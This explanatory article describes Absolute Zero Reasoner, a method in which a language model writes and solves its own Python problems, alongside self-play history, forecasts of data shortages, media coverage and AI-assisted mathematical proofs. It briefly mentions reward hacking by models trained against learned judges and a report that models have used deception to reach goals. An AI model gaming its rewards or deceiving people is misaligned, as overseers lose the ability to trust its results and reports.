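# Absolute Zero Reasoner and the prospect of training AI without human data

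## What language models take from people, and what self-play is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages, and at each stage people supply material such as text to learn from, problems to attempt or answers to compare with. In self-play, a model learns from opponents or problems that it or its copies produce. This method made programs superhuman at chess and Go in the 2010s. Researchers have since applied it to language models, most visibly with Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a 2025 method in which a model writes its own programming problems and learns from solving them.

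### From pretraining to the zero setting

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 English words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning.

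People supply the text that language models train on. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, probably more than 100 trillion tokens, and the usual training set at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), small Pythia models needed about 230 billion words to reach a moderate command of grammar, while a child has met roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. The comparison is loose, because children also see and touch things and talk to people.

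This stage produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Nobody has yet trained it to answer questions or to reason at length before answering.

A common next step is to train the model to imitate worked solutions. For example, a human expert or a stronger AI model might write down a question (what is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?), a line of reasoning (pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add up to 101) and the answer, 5,050. In *Absolute Zero*, the paper that introduced AZR, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write such an example as a triple (x, c\*, y\*), for question, reasoning and answer. Training raises the probability that the model produces c\* and y\* when it receives x. Zhao and colleagues see both sources of examples as limited, because expert labour is hard to expand and the strongest model at any given time has no stronger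 model to copy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning is trial and error: the model makes many attempts, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. In RLVR the data shrink to pairs (x, y\*). The model writes its own reasoning and an answer y, a program compares y with y\*, and training pushes up the average reward:

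J(θ) = E[ r(y, y\*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, r is the reward (typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise), and E is the average over the questions and the model's attempts at them. A model that reaches 5,050 by adding a hundred numbers one at a time gets the same reward as one that spots the pairs. For programming problems, tests usually replace the known answer. A computer runs the model's program and checks its output. People still choose the questions and supply the answers or tests. Zhao and colleagues credit RLVR to a 2024 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues on the model Tülu 3.

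Developers often train a model on some worked solutions before they start RLVR. The zero setting skips that step and applies RLVR directly to the base model. Zhao and colleagues trace this setting to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "Zero" means only that the model skips the worked solutions. Two models that followed R1 still trained on curated mathematics problems, 57,000 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 8,500 for SimpleRL-Zoo. Base models have also seen a great deal of human reasoning during pretraining, because the web is full of textbooks and homework forums.

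### The six human inputs

Across these stages, people may supply six kinds of input:

1. **Pretraining text.** Example: the web pages in Common Crawl.
2. **The set of tasks.** Example: the 57,000 mathematics problems behind Open-Reasoner-Zero.
3. **Reference answers.** Example: the number 5,050, stored next to the question about the sum from 1 to 100.
4. **The verifier or environment**, which decides if an answer is right. Example: the Python interpreter, a program that runs code in the Python language and shows its output.
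5. **The training design**, meaning prompts, rewards and settings. Example: the decision to give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.
6. **The test problems used to choose that design.** Example: a set of competition problems on which researchers compare two reward rules before keeping the better one. The model never trains on these problems, yet they have shaped its training.

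### Self-play in board games

A system can learn a lot without half of that list, at least in a board game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games.

AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose parameters are random, so its first games are nonsense. The network takes in a board position and puts out p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result. Before each move the program searches ahead through 800 simulated lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried. The search yields a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules then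 fix the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the result. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network plays the next games against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

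AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 44 million games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess world champion, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. During training it also independently discovered the twelve openings most popular with human players.

Silver and colleagues list what people supplied to AlphaZero. It had complete knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, tell when a game had ended and score it. It also had an encoding of the board and moves suited to each game; the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness went into the search; and a maximum length, after which a chess game counted as a draw. Of the six inputs, AlphaZero had no pretraining text and no reference answers, and its only task was the game itself. The verifier and the training design came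 entirely from people. DeepMind had already worked out much of that design on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for Go.

The same method worked across games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Why language is harder

A short program can determine who won a chess game, but not whether a legal argument is sound or a summary is fair. Developers can train a second model to judge these, but Zhao and colleagues warn that learned judges are prone to hacking, where the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good.

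Chess also provides its own variety. Two players trying to beat each other keep reaching positions that neither has seen before, and every one is a valid problem. A model that answers questions has no opponent to create new problems for it, so a person or a program has to write new questions, make sure they have answers, and keep them varied.

Self-play with language usually starts from a base model, which has been trained on human text, because a language model with random parameters outputs gibberish that almost never earns a reward. In contrast, a game-playing program that moves at random still wins some games against another random player, which is enough for learning to begin.

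### Earlier machines that set their own problems

Programs that invent their own questions are older than large language models. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. They credit him with a setup in which one agent proposes questions, another predicts the answers, and both improve as they go.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, gave the idea a stricter form. PowerPlay searches for a new task paired with a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver cannot do the task and the changed solver can do both the new task and every task learned before. The search then starts again from the new solver. It tries simple pairs first. An early task can be as trivial as copying an input to the output, but once the solver has that skill, the task no longer counts as new. Doing an old task in less time or with less memory can also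 qualify.

Schmidhuber modeled PowerPlay on infants, who seem to invent small tasks for themselves and get bored with each one once they master it. PowerPlay needs no human text, and its tasks need not come from people. But each task must include a mechanical procedure for deciding whether the solver has succeeded, and a person must define what kinds of solver the search may consider. People still supply the verifier and the training design, as they did with AlphaZero. The third condition is also slow to check, because the program may spend most of its time confirming that the solver can still do every earlier task.

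Two of AZR's creators, Andrew Zhao and Zilong Zheng, named Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of Inria, the French computer science institute, as a second forerunner in WIRED's *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions* (2026). Oudeyer studies curiosity, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Children need it to learn independently, and Oudeyer holds that the same mechanism can work in machines, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Mind of an AI*. In a program, curiosity is a reward that the agent computes for itself. The first curious agents rewarded themselves for prediction errors, so they sought out whatever they predicted badly. This method is flawed because a screen of random static stays unpredictable forever and teaches nothing. A good self-set problem is one the learner can't solve yet but can learn to solve, and PowerPlay's first two conditions require the same thing.

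### The fear of running out

AlphaZero could generate as many games as its chips allowed, but the supply of human text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to estimate when that supply will run short.

They first estimated the supply of text. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in these figures, they estimated that the indexed web held around 510 trillion tokens in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. But a model can usefully train on the same text several times, which increases the effective supply up to fivefold. With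 both corrections, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest that developers had disclosed held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected that training sets would match the supply of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median, and perhaps a year sooner if developers kept training models on more text than their size requires. Hiring writers would hardly help, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

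Later publications have mostly repeated this forecast. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025), a feature in *Nature*, also predicted that training sets would match the supply of public online text around 2028, and added that websites were increasingly blocking the programs that collect text for training. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still gives a range of 2026 to 2032, according to a commentary in The Living Library. A rough check suggests that the early end of that range is plausible. If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's roughly 100 trillion tokens are usable, that is 10 to 40 trillion tokens, and the largest training sets already hold 20 trillion. Repeating text and using the rest of the web would provide some extra room.

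Some languages have less text to train on than others. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets. AI companies have also turned to printed books. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"; TMTPost, July 2026) describes single orders of between 1,000 and a million volumes.

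Running out of human text need not stop progress, and Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find a way round the shortage. One candidate was synthetic data, which is text that models generate, but they found mixed evidence for it. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human text helps. Synthetic data had worked best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games, and they were unsure whether this success would extend to ordinary language. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains models to turn existing human documents into additional training text, which extends the human supply but does not replace it.

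Zhao and colleagues cite the forecast as a reason to do without human problems, but Villalobos and colleagues counted web text, the first of the six inputs. The zero setting uses the second and third, problems with known answers, which are scarce because experts have to write and check them. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* reports growing demand for specialised, expert-level data but gives no date when it will run out. A model that sets its own problems relieves the shortage of expert-written problems, but it does not relieve the shortage of web text as long as it starts from a base model.

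## How WIRED and other outlets presented the result in January 2026

AZR is one attempt to relieve the shortage of expert-written problems. In AZR, a language model writes short Python problems and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks its answers. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for writing problems it can solve only some of the time.

Zhao and colleagues posted their paper in May 2025, but it reached a much wider audience on 7 January 2026, when WIRED published *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions*. The headline made the idea sound newer than it was. In August 2025, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar method, in which a person names a topic in a single prompt, such as algebra word problems, and the model writes its own questions about it. The WIRED article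 also mentioned two projects by other groups, Agent0 and a self-play system for software engineering.

### What WIRED reported

WIRED opened its article by arguing that even the best AI models are "essentially copycats", because they learn either from examples of human work or by attempting problems that people have set. It presented AZR as learning in a more human way, by generating interesting questions for itself and then looking for the answers.

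Andrew Zhao, the paper's first author, compared this with growing up, when children first imitate their parents and teachers but later ask their own questions and may surpass the people who taught them. Zilong Zheng of BIGAI told WIRED that once models can get beyond human teaching, "it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

The comparison with children is only partly accurate. Before AZR writes its first problem, its base model has already been trained on far more text than any child will ever read. AZR's questions are also much narrower than a child's, since each one is about what a short program does.

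WIRED's account of the results was more restrained than the paper's. It reported that the method significantly improved the coding and reasoning skills of two versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that AZR beat some models trained on human-curated data. Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract that AZR has the best overall performance of any model in the zero setting.

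WIRED also cautioned that, for now, the system works only on problems that a computer can easily check, such as those in mathematics or coding. It suggested that the method might later extend to browsing the web or doing office chores, perhaps with an AI model judging whether each action was correct. That would reintroduce learned judges, which are vulnerable to reward hacking and which AZR avoids by using a Python interpreter.

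### How the story changed in retelling

The technology forum Slashdot reposted several paragraphs of the article, including the caveat. Many of its readers were scornful. One pictured a snake eating its own tail, and another thought the method would only amplify "GIGO" ("garbage in, garbage out"). A third asked why it would, given that AlphaGo had become superhuman by playing against itself. In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that the method should work quite well if the system can test its results, but will probably amplify garbage if it has no valid test. AZR has such a test, because running a program shows what it prints.

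Another Slashdot reader asked whether the model would have to start from scratch if given the same problem again. It would not, because AZR's training makes lasting changes to the model's parameters. But the model learns only during training, so it doesn't learn from questions people ask after downloading the finished version.

WebProNews promised "perpetual learning" and credited the work to Anthropic's Claude, although Zhao and colleagues, at two Chinese institutions and an American university, built AZR on Qwen and Llama models. A post on the AI2Work blog dated 8 January reused WIRED's headline, *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions*, and presented the idea as a way for companies to keep improving their models while holding down computing costs. AZR does save the cost of buying problems, but it uses extra computing on each one because the model has to write the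 problem and then attempt it several times to establish how hard it is.

In *Do AI Models Learn Best by Self-Questioning?*, an article for the site Villpress, Hills turned WIRED's "essentially copycats" into the unqualified claim that AI models "have always learned by copying" until something changed in 2025. That is wrong, since AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 without studying any human games. Hills also called the new approach RLVR, but RLVR is an older and broader method that normally uses problems people have chosen.

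Not all coverage exaggerated the result. The AI Report's *AI Models Developing Self-Questioning Learning Capabilities* repeated WIRED's line that the method "might point the way to superintelligence", but described this as a possible direction rather than a confirmed outcome. It also limited the claim about needing less human data to "certain scenarios".

Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), published on 27 January, grouped several kinds of self-improvement together but did not mention AZR. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was looking into models that keep learning after training, while people use them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Richard Socher of You.com was starting a company to automate research. AZR does not keep learning while in use or automate research. It has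 more in common with AlphaZero, which Axios described as an earlier form of the same idea.

Hassabis also explained why success in games may not carry over. A chess program can easily check whether a planned series of moves is legal, but "the real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game". In this respect, AZR is much closer to chess than to the real world, because a Python program is about as orderly an environment as a chessboard. Axios added that researchers had already seen models use deception to reach their goals.

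### Checking the claims against the paper

The table below compares the main factual claims with the work that Zhao and colleagues describe.

| Claim | Outlet | Does the paper support it as worded? |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes Python problems, solves them, and learns from its successes and failures | WIRED | Yes |
| The method improved 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen | WIRED | Yes; a 3-billion-parameter version also improved |
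| AZR beat some models that had human-curated data | WIRED | Yes |
| It works only on easily checked problems, such as mathematics or coding | WIRED | Mostly; AZR practises only on code, and mathematics appears in its tests |
| It might extend to web browsing and office chores | WIRED | No; this is a hope for later work |
| It removes the need for human-provided training data in certain scenarios | The AI Report | Yes, for the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning |
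| It keeps computing costs in check | AI2Work's post | No; writing and grading problems takes extra computing |
| Models that write their own problems are what RLVR means | Hills | No; Zhao and colleagues define RLVR by its checkable rewards |
| Models reward themselves when they get things right | Hills | No; the Python interpreter decides which answers are right |
| The work belongs to Anthropic's Claude | WebProNews | No |
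| Models will learn perpetually | WebProNews | No; the training loop can repeat indefinitely, but that does not mean the gains continue |

WIRED's account of the research is largely accurate. Most of the errors appeared in retellings, though the paper's own wording contributed to some of them. Zhao and colleagues wrote "ZERO DATA" under their first chart, and their abstract describes AZR as trained entirely without external data. They mean that nobody supplied problems or answers for the reinforcement learning stage. A reader who stops at the abstract could easily conclude that the model had never learned from human data, when it had been through ordinary pretraining.

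### Is solving a human problem a kind of copying?

The copycat claim is harder to check because it depends partly on what counts as copying. It was broadly fair as a description of AI training in January 2026, since developers pretrained language models on human text and most of the problems used in later training also came from people. But WIRED also counted solving a human-set problem as copying, which stretches the word.

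In RLVR, a model has to find its own reasoning rather than copy someone else's, as it does when it imitates worked solutions. Similarly, a pupil who adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 in an unusual way has not copied the teacher, even though the teacher set the problem and already knew the answer.

Problems that people can state but have not solved test a model better than ones people have already solved, because the model has no human solution to copy. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved many of these unsolved problems.

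#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 unsolved problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributed the results to an unreleased internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven.

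Dent (2026) reported for Engadget, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent and that people did very little beyond choosing the problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line, but none of these three did.

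Lean code is strong evidence only if it states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, illustrates this with an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless author may write a version that is false because the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. A person, or another carefully checked program, has to compare the statement with the intended theorem.

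For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena saw no reason to expect that the remaining checks, which were unfinished in November, would fail.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

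Six weeks after OpenAI's release, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) for a standard estimate of that number, which comes from adding up 1/log t as t runs from 2 to x. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some fixed number C and all x from 2 upwards,

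|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

The estimate never misses by much more than the square root of x. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,627. The difference is 129, well below the square root of one million, which is 1,000. Mathematicians had checked many such cases, but for more than 160 years nobody could prove that the pattern continues forever.

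Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

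Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude cannot have copied the proof, but a great deal of human mathematics went into it. Alpöge began with a simplified setting in which two different ideas fitted together, then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the technical argument. The general strategy derives from one Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier version of the problem. The proof also uses many published results, which Rubinstein has catalogued in a 265-page guide for human readers.

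No one fully understood the proof when it appeared, and people have only begun to work through it. The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, compared Alpöge's feat to finding a book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book, and taking it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this undersells Alpöge's part in the search. Still, the comparison captures the fact that a proof can now exist before anyone has understood it.

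#### What the proofs imply for human data

These results are evidence against calling the models "copycats". The models did largely recombine techniques from human papers, and Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's, from August 2026, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. But human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and almost all of them would count as copycats if recombining known techniques to prove something new were copying.

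They are much weaker evidence that AI can do without human data, because a model can go beyond what people know and still depend on them for most of what it learned. The models' training began with enormous amounts of human text and had finished by the time people gave them these problems. Lean and Mathlib were also human creations, at least at the start, and checking that 17 million lines of code were correct would have taken far longer without them.

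The proofs also don't show that models can find good questions, which is the skill AZR tries to train. People chose the Riemann hypothesis and the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used. The August result comes closest to an exception. Asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but proved something else of interest, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. Claude then suggested that a human number theorist check the work.

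The autumn results weaken one argument for having models set their own problems. Zhao and colleagues worry that a system more capable than people may have little left to learn from tasks set by humans. But people can state problems far harder than any they can solve, and a proof checker can verify a solution that nobody knew beforehand, so developers could in principle train models on open problems with no reference answers.

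A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns a reward of zero. Open problems would be useless for training the small models in AZR, and even OpenAI's much stronger model made no reported progress on about ten out of every eleven of them. A model that writes its own problems can aim for ones it solves some of the time. This is a better argument for AZR than the idea that it frees AI from copying.

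## How Absolute Zero Reasoner works and what people still supply

The language model in AZR writes programming problems as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Both roles use the same parameters, so what the model learns in one role also changes how it behaves in the other.

### One program, three kinds of problem

Every problem starts from a triplet (p, i, o): a program p, an input i, and the output o that the program returns for that input. Take this short function:

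```python
def f(x):
    return sorted(set(x))[-2]
```

For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], `set` drops the repeated 3, `sorted` orders the rest as [1, 2, 3], and `[-2]` picks the second item from the end, so the output is 2. In general, f returns the second-largest distinct number in a list.

AZR makes a problem by hiding one part of the triplet. In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and must predict the output, 2. Python compares values rather than text, so an answer of 2.0 would also pass.

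In abduction, the solver is given the program and the output and has to find an input. The proposer's input was [3, 1, 3, 2], but [2, 5] also gives 2, as do infinitely many other lists. AZR therefore runs the program on the solver's input, rather than comparing it with the original, and accepts it if the output is 2.

Zhao and colleagues compare abduction to trial and error, and the model works this way in one of their published transcripts. It is given a function that keeps a running total of a list, looks for two totals that differ by a target number, and returns the first of them. Asked for an input that makes the function return 1, the model tries the list [1, 2] with target 1, works through the totals and finds that no pair fits. After several more failures it tries [2, −1, 1] with target 1, which works. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer counts as correct.

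In induction, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes an existing program and supplies ten inputs and a short message about what the program does. Python then computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and its program must also give the right outputs for the other five.

The hidden pairs catch programs that fit only the visible examples. Suppose the solver sees that [5, 9] gives 5 and [1, 4, 6] gives 4. The simpler program `sorted(x)[-2]` fits both, because neither list repeats a number. But for [3, 1, 3, 2] it returns 3 instead of 2, so a hidden pair with a repeated number would expose the mistake. Hidden pairs also catch programs that just store the visible answers. The message helps the solver identify the intended function, since infinitely many functions fit any five examples.

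### One round of training

Before training begins, the base model fills a buffer, a store of past problems. People give it one starting triplet, built on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The model then writes new programs and inputs until it has 256 valid triplets. Its parameters do not change during this stage. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model could have started without the triplet people supplied. They included it to show that users can choose the starting programs.

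Each round of training then has seven steps:

1. **Sample.** AZR picks six past triplets at random from the buffer and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. **Propose.** The model writes a new program and an input, with instructions to make them different from the examples. For induction, it receives one stored program and writes the ten inputs and the message.
3. **Run.** Python runs the program on the input. If the program returns something without an error, that becomes the output and completes the triplet.
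4. **Check.** AZR rejects programs that use certain banned modules, then runs the program a second time and rejects it if the output has changed.
5. **Solve.** The model attempts the valid problems, with eight attempts at each new one to estimate how hard it is.
6. **Reward.** The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
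7. **Update.** Training makes the responses that did better than average more likely and the others less likely.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 reject many programs that look reasonable. The example function crashes on the list [7], because a list with one item has no second-largest number. In an induction problem, one such input among the ten invalidates the whole set.

AZR runs each program a second time because it can't mark answers to a program whose output keeps changing. Two matching runs don't prove that a program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A program that tosses a virtual coin would give matching results half the time. The list of 15 banned modules and functions rules out most programs that could pass by chance, since it includes Python's tools for random numbers, dates and times. It also covers tools that could interfere with the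 computer running the code.

Every valid triplet goes into the buffer, even if it earns no reward. If the model writes too few valid problems in a round, AZR makes up the shortfall with old ones, so the solver always has enough to train on.

This safety net can hide a proposer that isn't working. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a three-person team's attempt to replicate AZR in about five days, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a single family of number-theory problems. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose by about ten percentage points over 200 epochs. But the proposer did not learn to format its problems correctly until about step 180, and until then the solver practised on problems the team had generated in advance. Once the proposer got the format right, the solver's accuracy fell, so most of the gain came from ordinary RLVR on the prepared problems. The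 run was not a successful replication, but it was too short and too narrow to count against AZR.

The original experiments were much larger. Training lasted 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote 64 proposals and 64 solutions for each of the three problem types, or 384 responses in all, and made up to 1,536 further attempts to estimate difficulty. Wingard puts the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model at about 60 hours on four A800 chips, a modest amount of computing by the standards of AI research.

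### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the eight attempts in which the solver succeeded:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1

r_propose = 1 − r̄ otherwise

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. A problem that the solver gets right every time or never gets right earns nothing.

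The reward formula gives the most to the hardest problems that the solver gets right at least once, and steadily less to easier ones. Zhao and colleagues instead write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most, and *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) repeats that description.

There is still some truth in the original description, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Let s be the solver's real chance of success on each attempt. On average, 1 − r̄ equals 1 − s. But when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − s)⁸, the proposer gets 0 instead of 1. Its average reward is therefore

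(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

| Solver's chance of success per attempt | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The proposer gets the highest average reward from problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Very hard problems give a low average reward because the solver usually fails all eight attempts. The best success rate for the proposer depends on the number of attempts. With 64 per problem, it would drop to about 6 per cent, and AZR would push the proposer towards much harder problems.

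Zhao and colleagues observed that when rewards rose for either the proposer or the solver, they often fell for the other. But the proposer earns no reward for impossible problems, so it has an incentive to match its problems to the solver's current ability.

### From rewards to updates

AZR also penalises bad formatting. The model must put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts of the response, a layout taken from DeepSeek's R1. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a response in the wrong format. For the proposer, a problem counts as correctly formatted only if it passes all the checks. An impossible problem that runs properly earns 0, so it scores higher than one that crashes.

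The raw rewards don't feed straight into the update. AZR first converts each one into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than others of its kind:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose half of the solver's deduction answers are right and the rest are wrong but well formatted. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If only a fifth are right, a right answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5, so training reinforces each right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

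AZR calculates μ and σ separately for six groups, one for each combination of role and problem type. This matters when some types are easier than others. For example, the solver might get four-fifths of deduction problems right but only a fifth of induction problems. If AZR pooled the two, half of all answers would be right, and each right answer would have an advantage of +1. With separate groups, a right induction answer has an advantage of +2 and a right deduction answer only +0.5, so training gives more weight to the model's weaker skill.

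The update then raises the probability of each token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much the model can gain from changing any one token's probability in a single update. Zhao and colleagues left out another common safeguard, a penalty for diverging from the base model.

### What the interpreter doesn't check

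A Python interpreter can check whether an answer is right, but not whether the problem was worth setting or the reasoning made sense. Two of the paper's published examples illustrate this.

In the first, the proposer plans an abduction problem that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning". The solver is supposed to work out how a program rearranged a jumbled list into a matrix, a grid of numbers. But the program the proposer then writes fills the grid with numbers that depend only on the list's length, so any list of 20 items produces the published output. A solver could still find this difficult, because it has to notice the trick and work out the length, but it isn't the problem the proposer described. AZR doesn't use such descriptions. It measures difficulty by how often the solver succeeds, which is a sound choice because the descriptions can be unreliable.

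In the second example, an induction problem, the solver has to write a program that sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the number at position i (counting from 0) by n − i, and adds up the results. The message gives this rule almost completely, so the task is mostly to translate it into Python. The solver's reasoning gets the multiplication wrong, includes a suspicion that the examples contain errors, and arrives at 0 as the output for the list [5], although the problem correctly gives 5. The solver still writes the right program, so it receives the full reward under AZR's rules, and training makes both the muddled reasoning and the correct program more likely.

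Over many problems, poor reasoning should lead to more wrong answers and so earn less reward. Any RLVR method that scores only the final answer depends on this. AZR depends on it more than a method that starts by imitating worked examples, because it has no human-written solutions to set a standard for the reasoning.

### Designs that did not help

Zhao and colleagues also describe several designs that they tried and dropped, and these are useful evidence about which parts of AZR matter.

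In one variant, Zhao and colleagues filled the starting buffer with human-written programs from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, instead of letting the model build its own. Coding scores were higher at first, but after more training they levelled off at about the same point as in ordinary AZR. Mathematics scores ended up lower. The researchers suggest that a model may learn mathematical reasoning better from programs it wrote itself.

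Another variant was meant to make problems harder by building new programs out of old ones. Half the time, AZR picked one to three stored programs and told the model to use them inside a new one. If g is an old program, the new program f should process g's output further, giving f(g(x)). The model often wrote an f that returned g(x) unchanged, so the new problem was no harder than the original. Zhao and colleagues note that they could have run both programs and penalised the model when the outputs matched, but they did not pursue this.

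They also tried removing comments from the proposer's code. Comments are notes for human readers that Python ignores, and the proposer sometimes used them to explain its programs. Removing them should have made the problems harder, but performance dropped significantly. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that comments were the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and that some problems can't be solved without hints. The final version of AZR strips comments from the programs in the starting buffer but leaves them in everything the model writes afterwards.

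Some programs gave away the input or output the solver was meant to find, in a variable the proposer had defined outside the function. Removing these variables also hurt performance, so AZR keeps them. Zhao and colleagues argue that the solver still has to reason even when the answer is visible. The proposer's reward should also limit the practice, because the proposer earns nothing for a problem the solver gets right every time.

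Other changes made little difference:

- **Predicting errors.** The proposer wrote programs that crash, and the solver had to name the type of error. This used more computing without any noticeable improvement.
- **Rewarding complexity.** The proposer earned extra for programs that scored highly on standard measures of code complexity.
- **Rewarding variety.** The proposer earned extra for programs that differed from the examples in its prompt, or for inputs and outputs that had rarely come up before.

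The last two may have been redundant, because in ordinary AZR the complexity and variety of the proposed programs rose during training without any special reward. But that variety may depend on how AZR chooses its examples. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent programs instead of choosing at random from the whole buffer, they saw signs of collapse.

### The six human inputs in AZR

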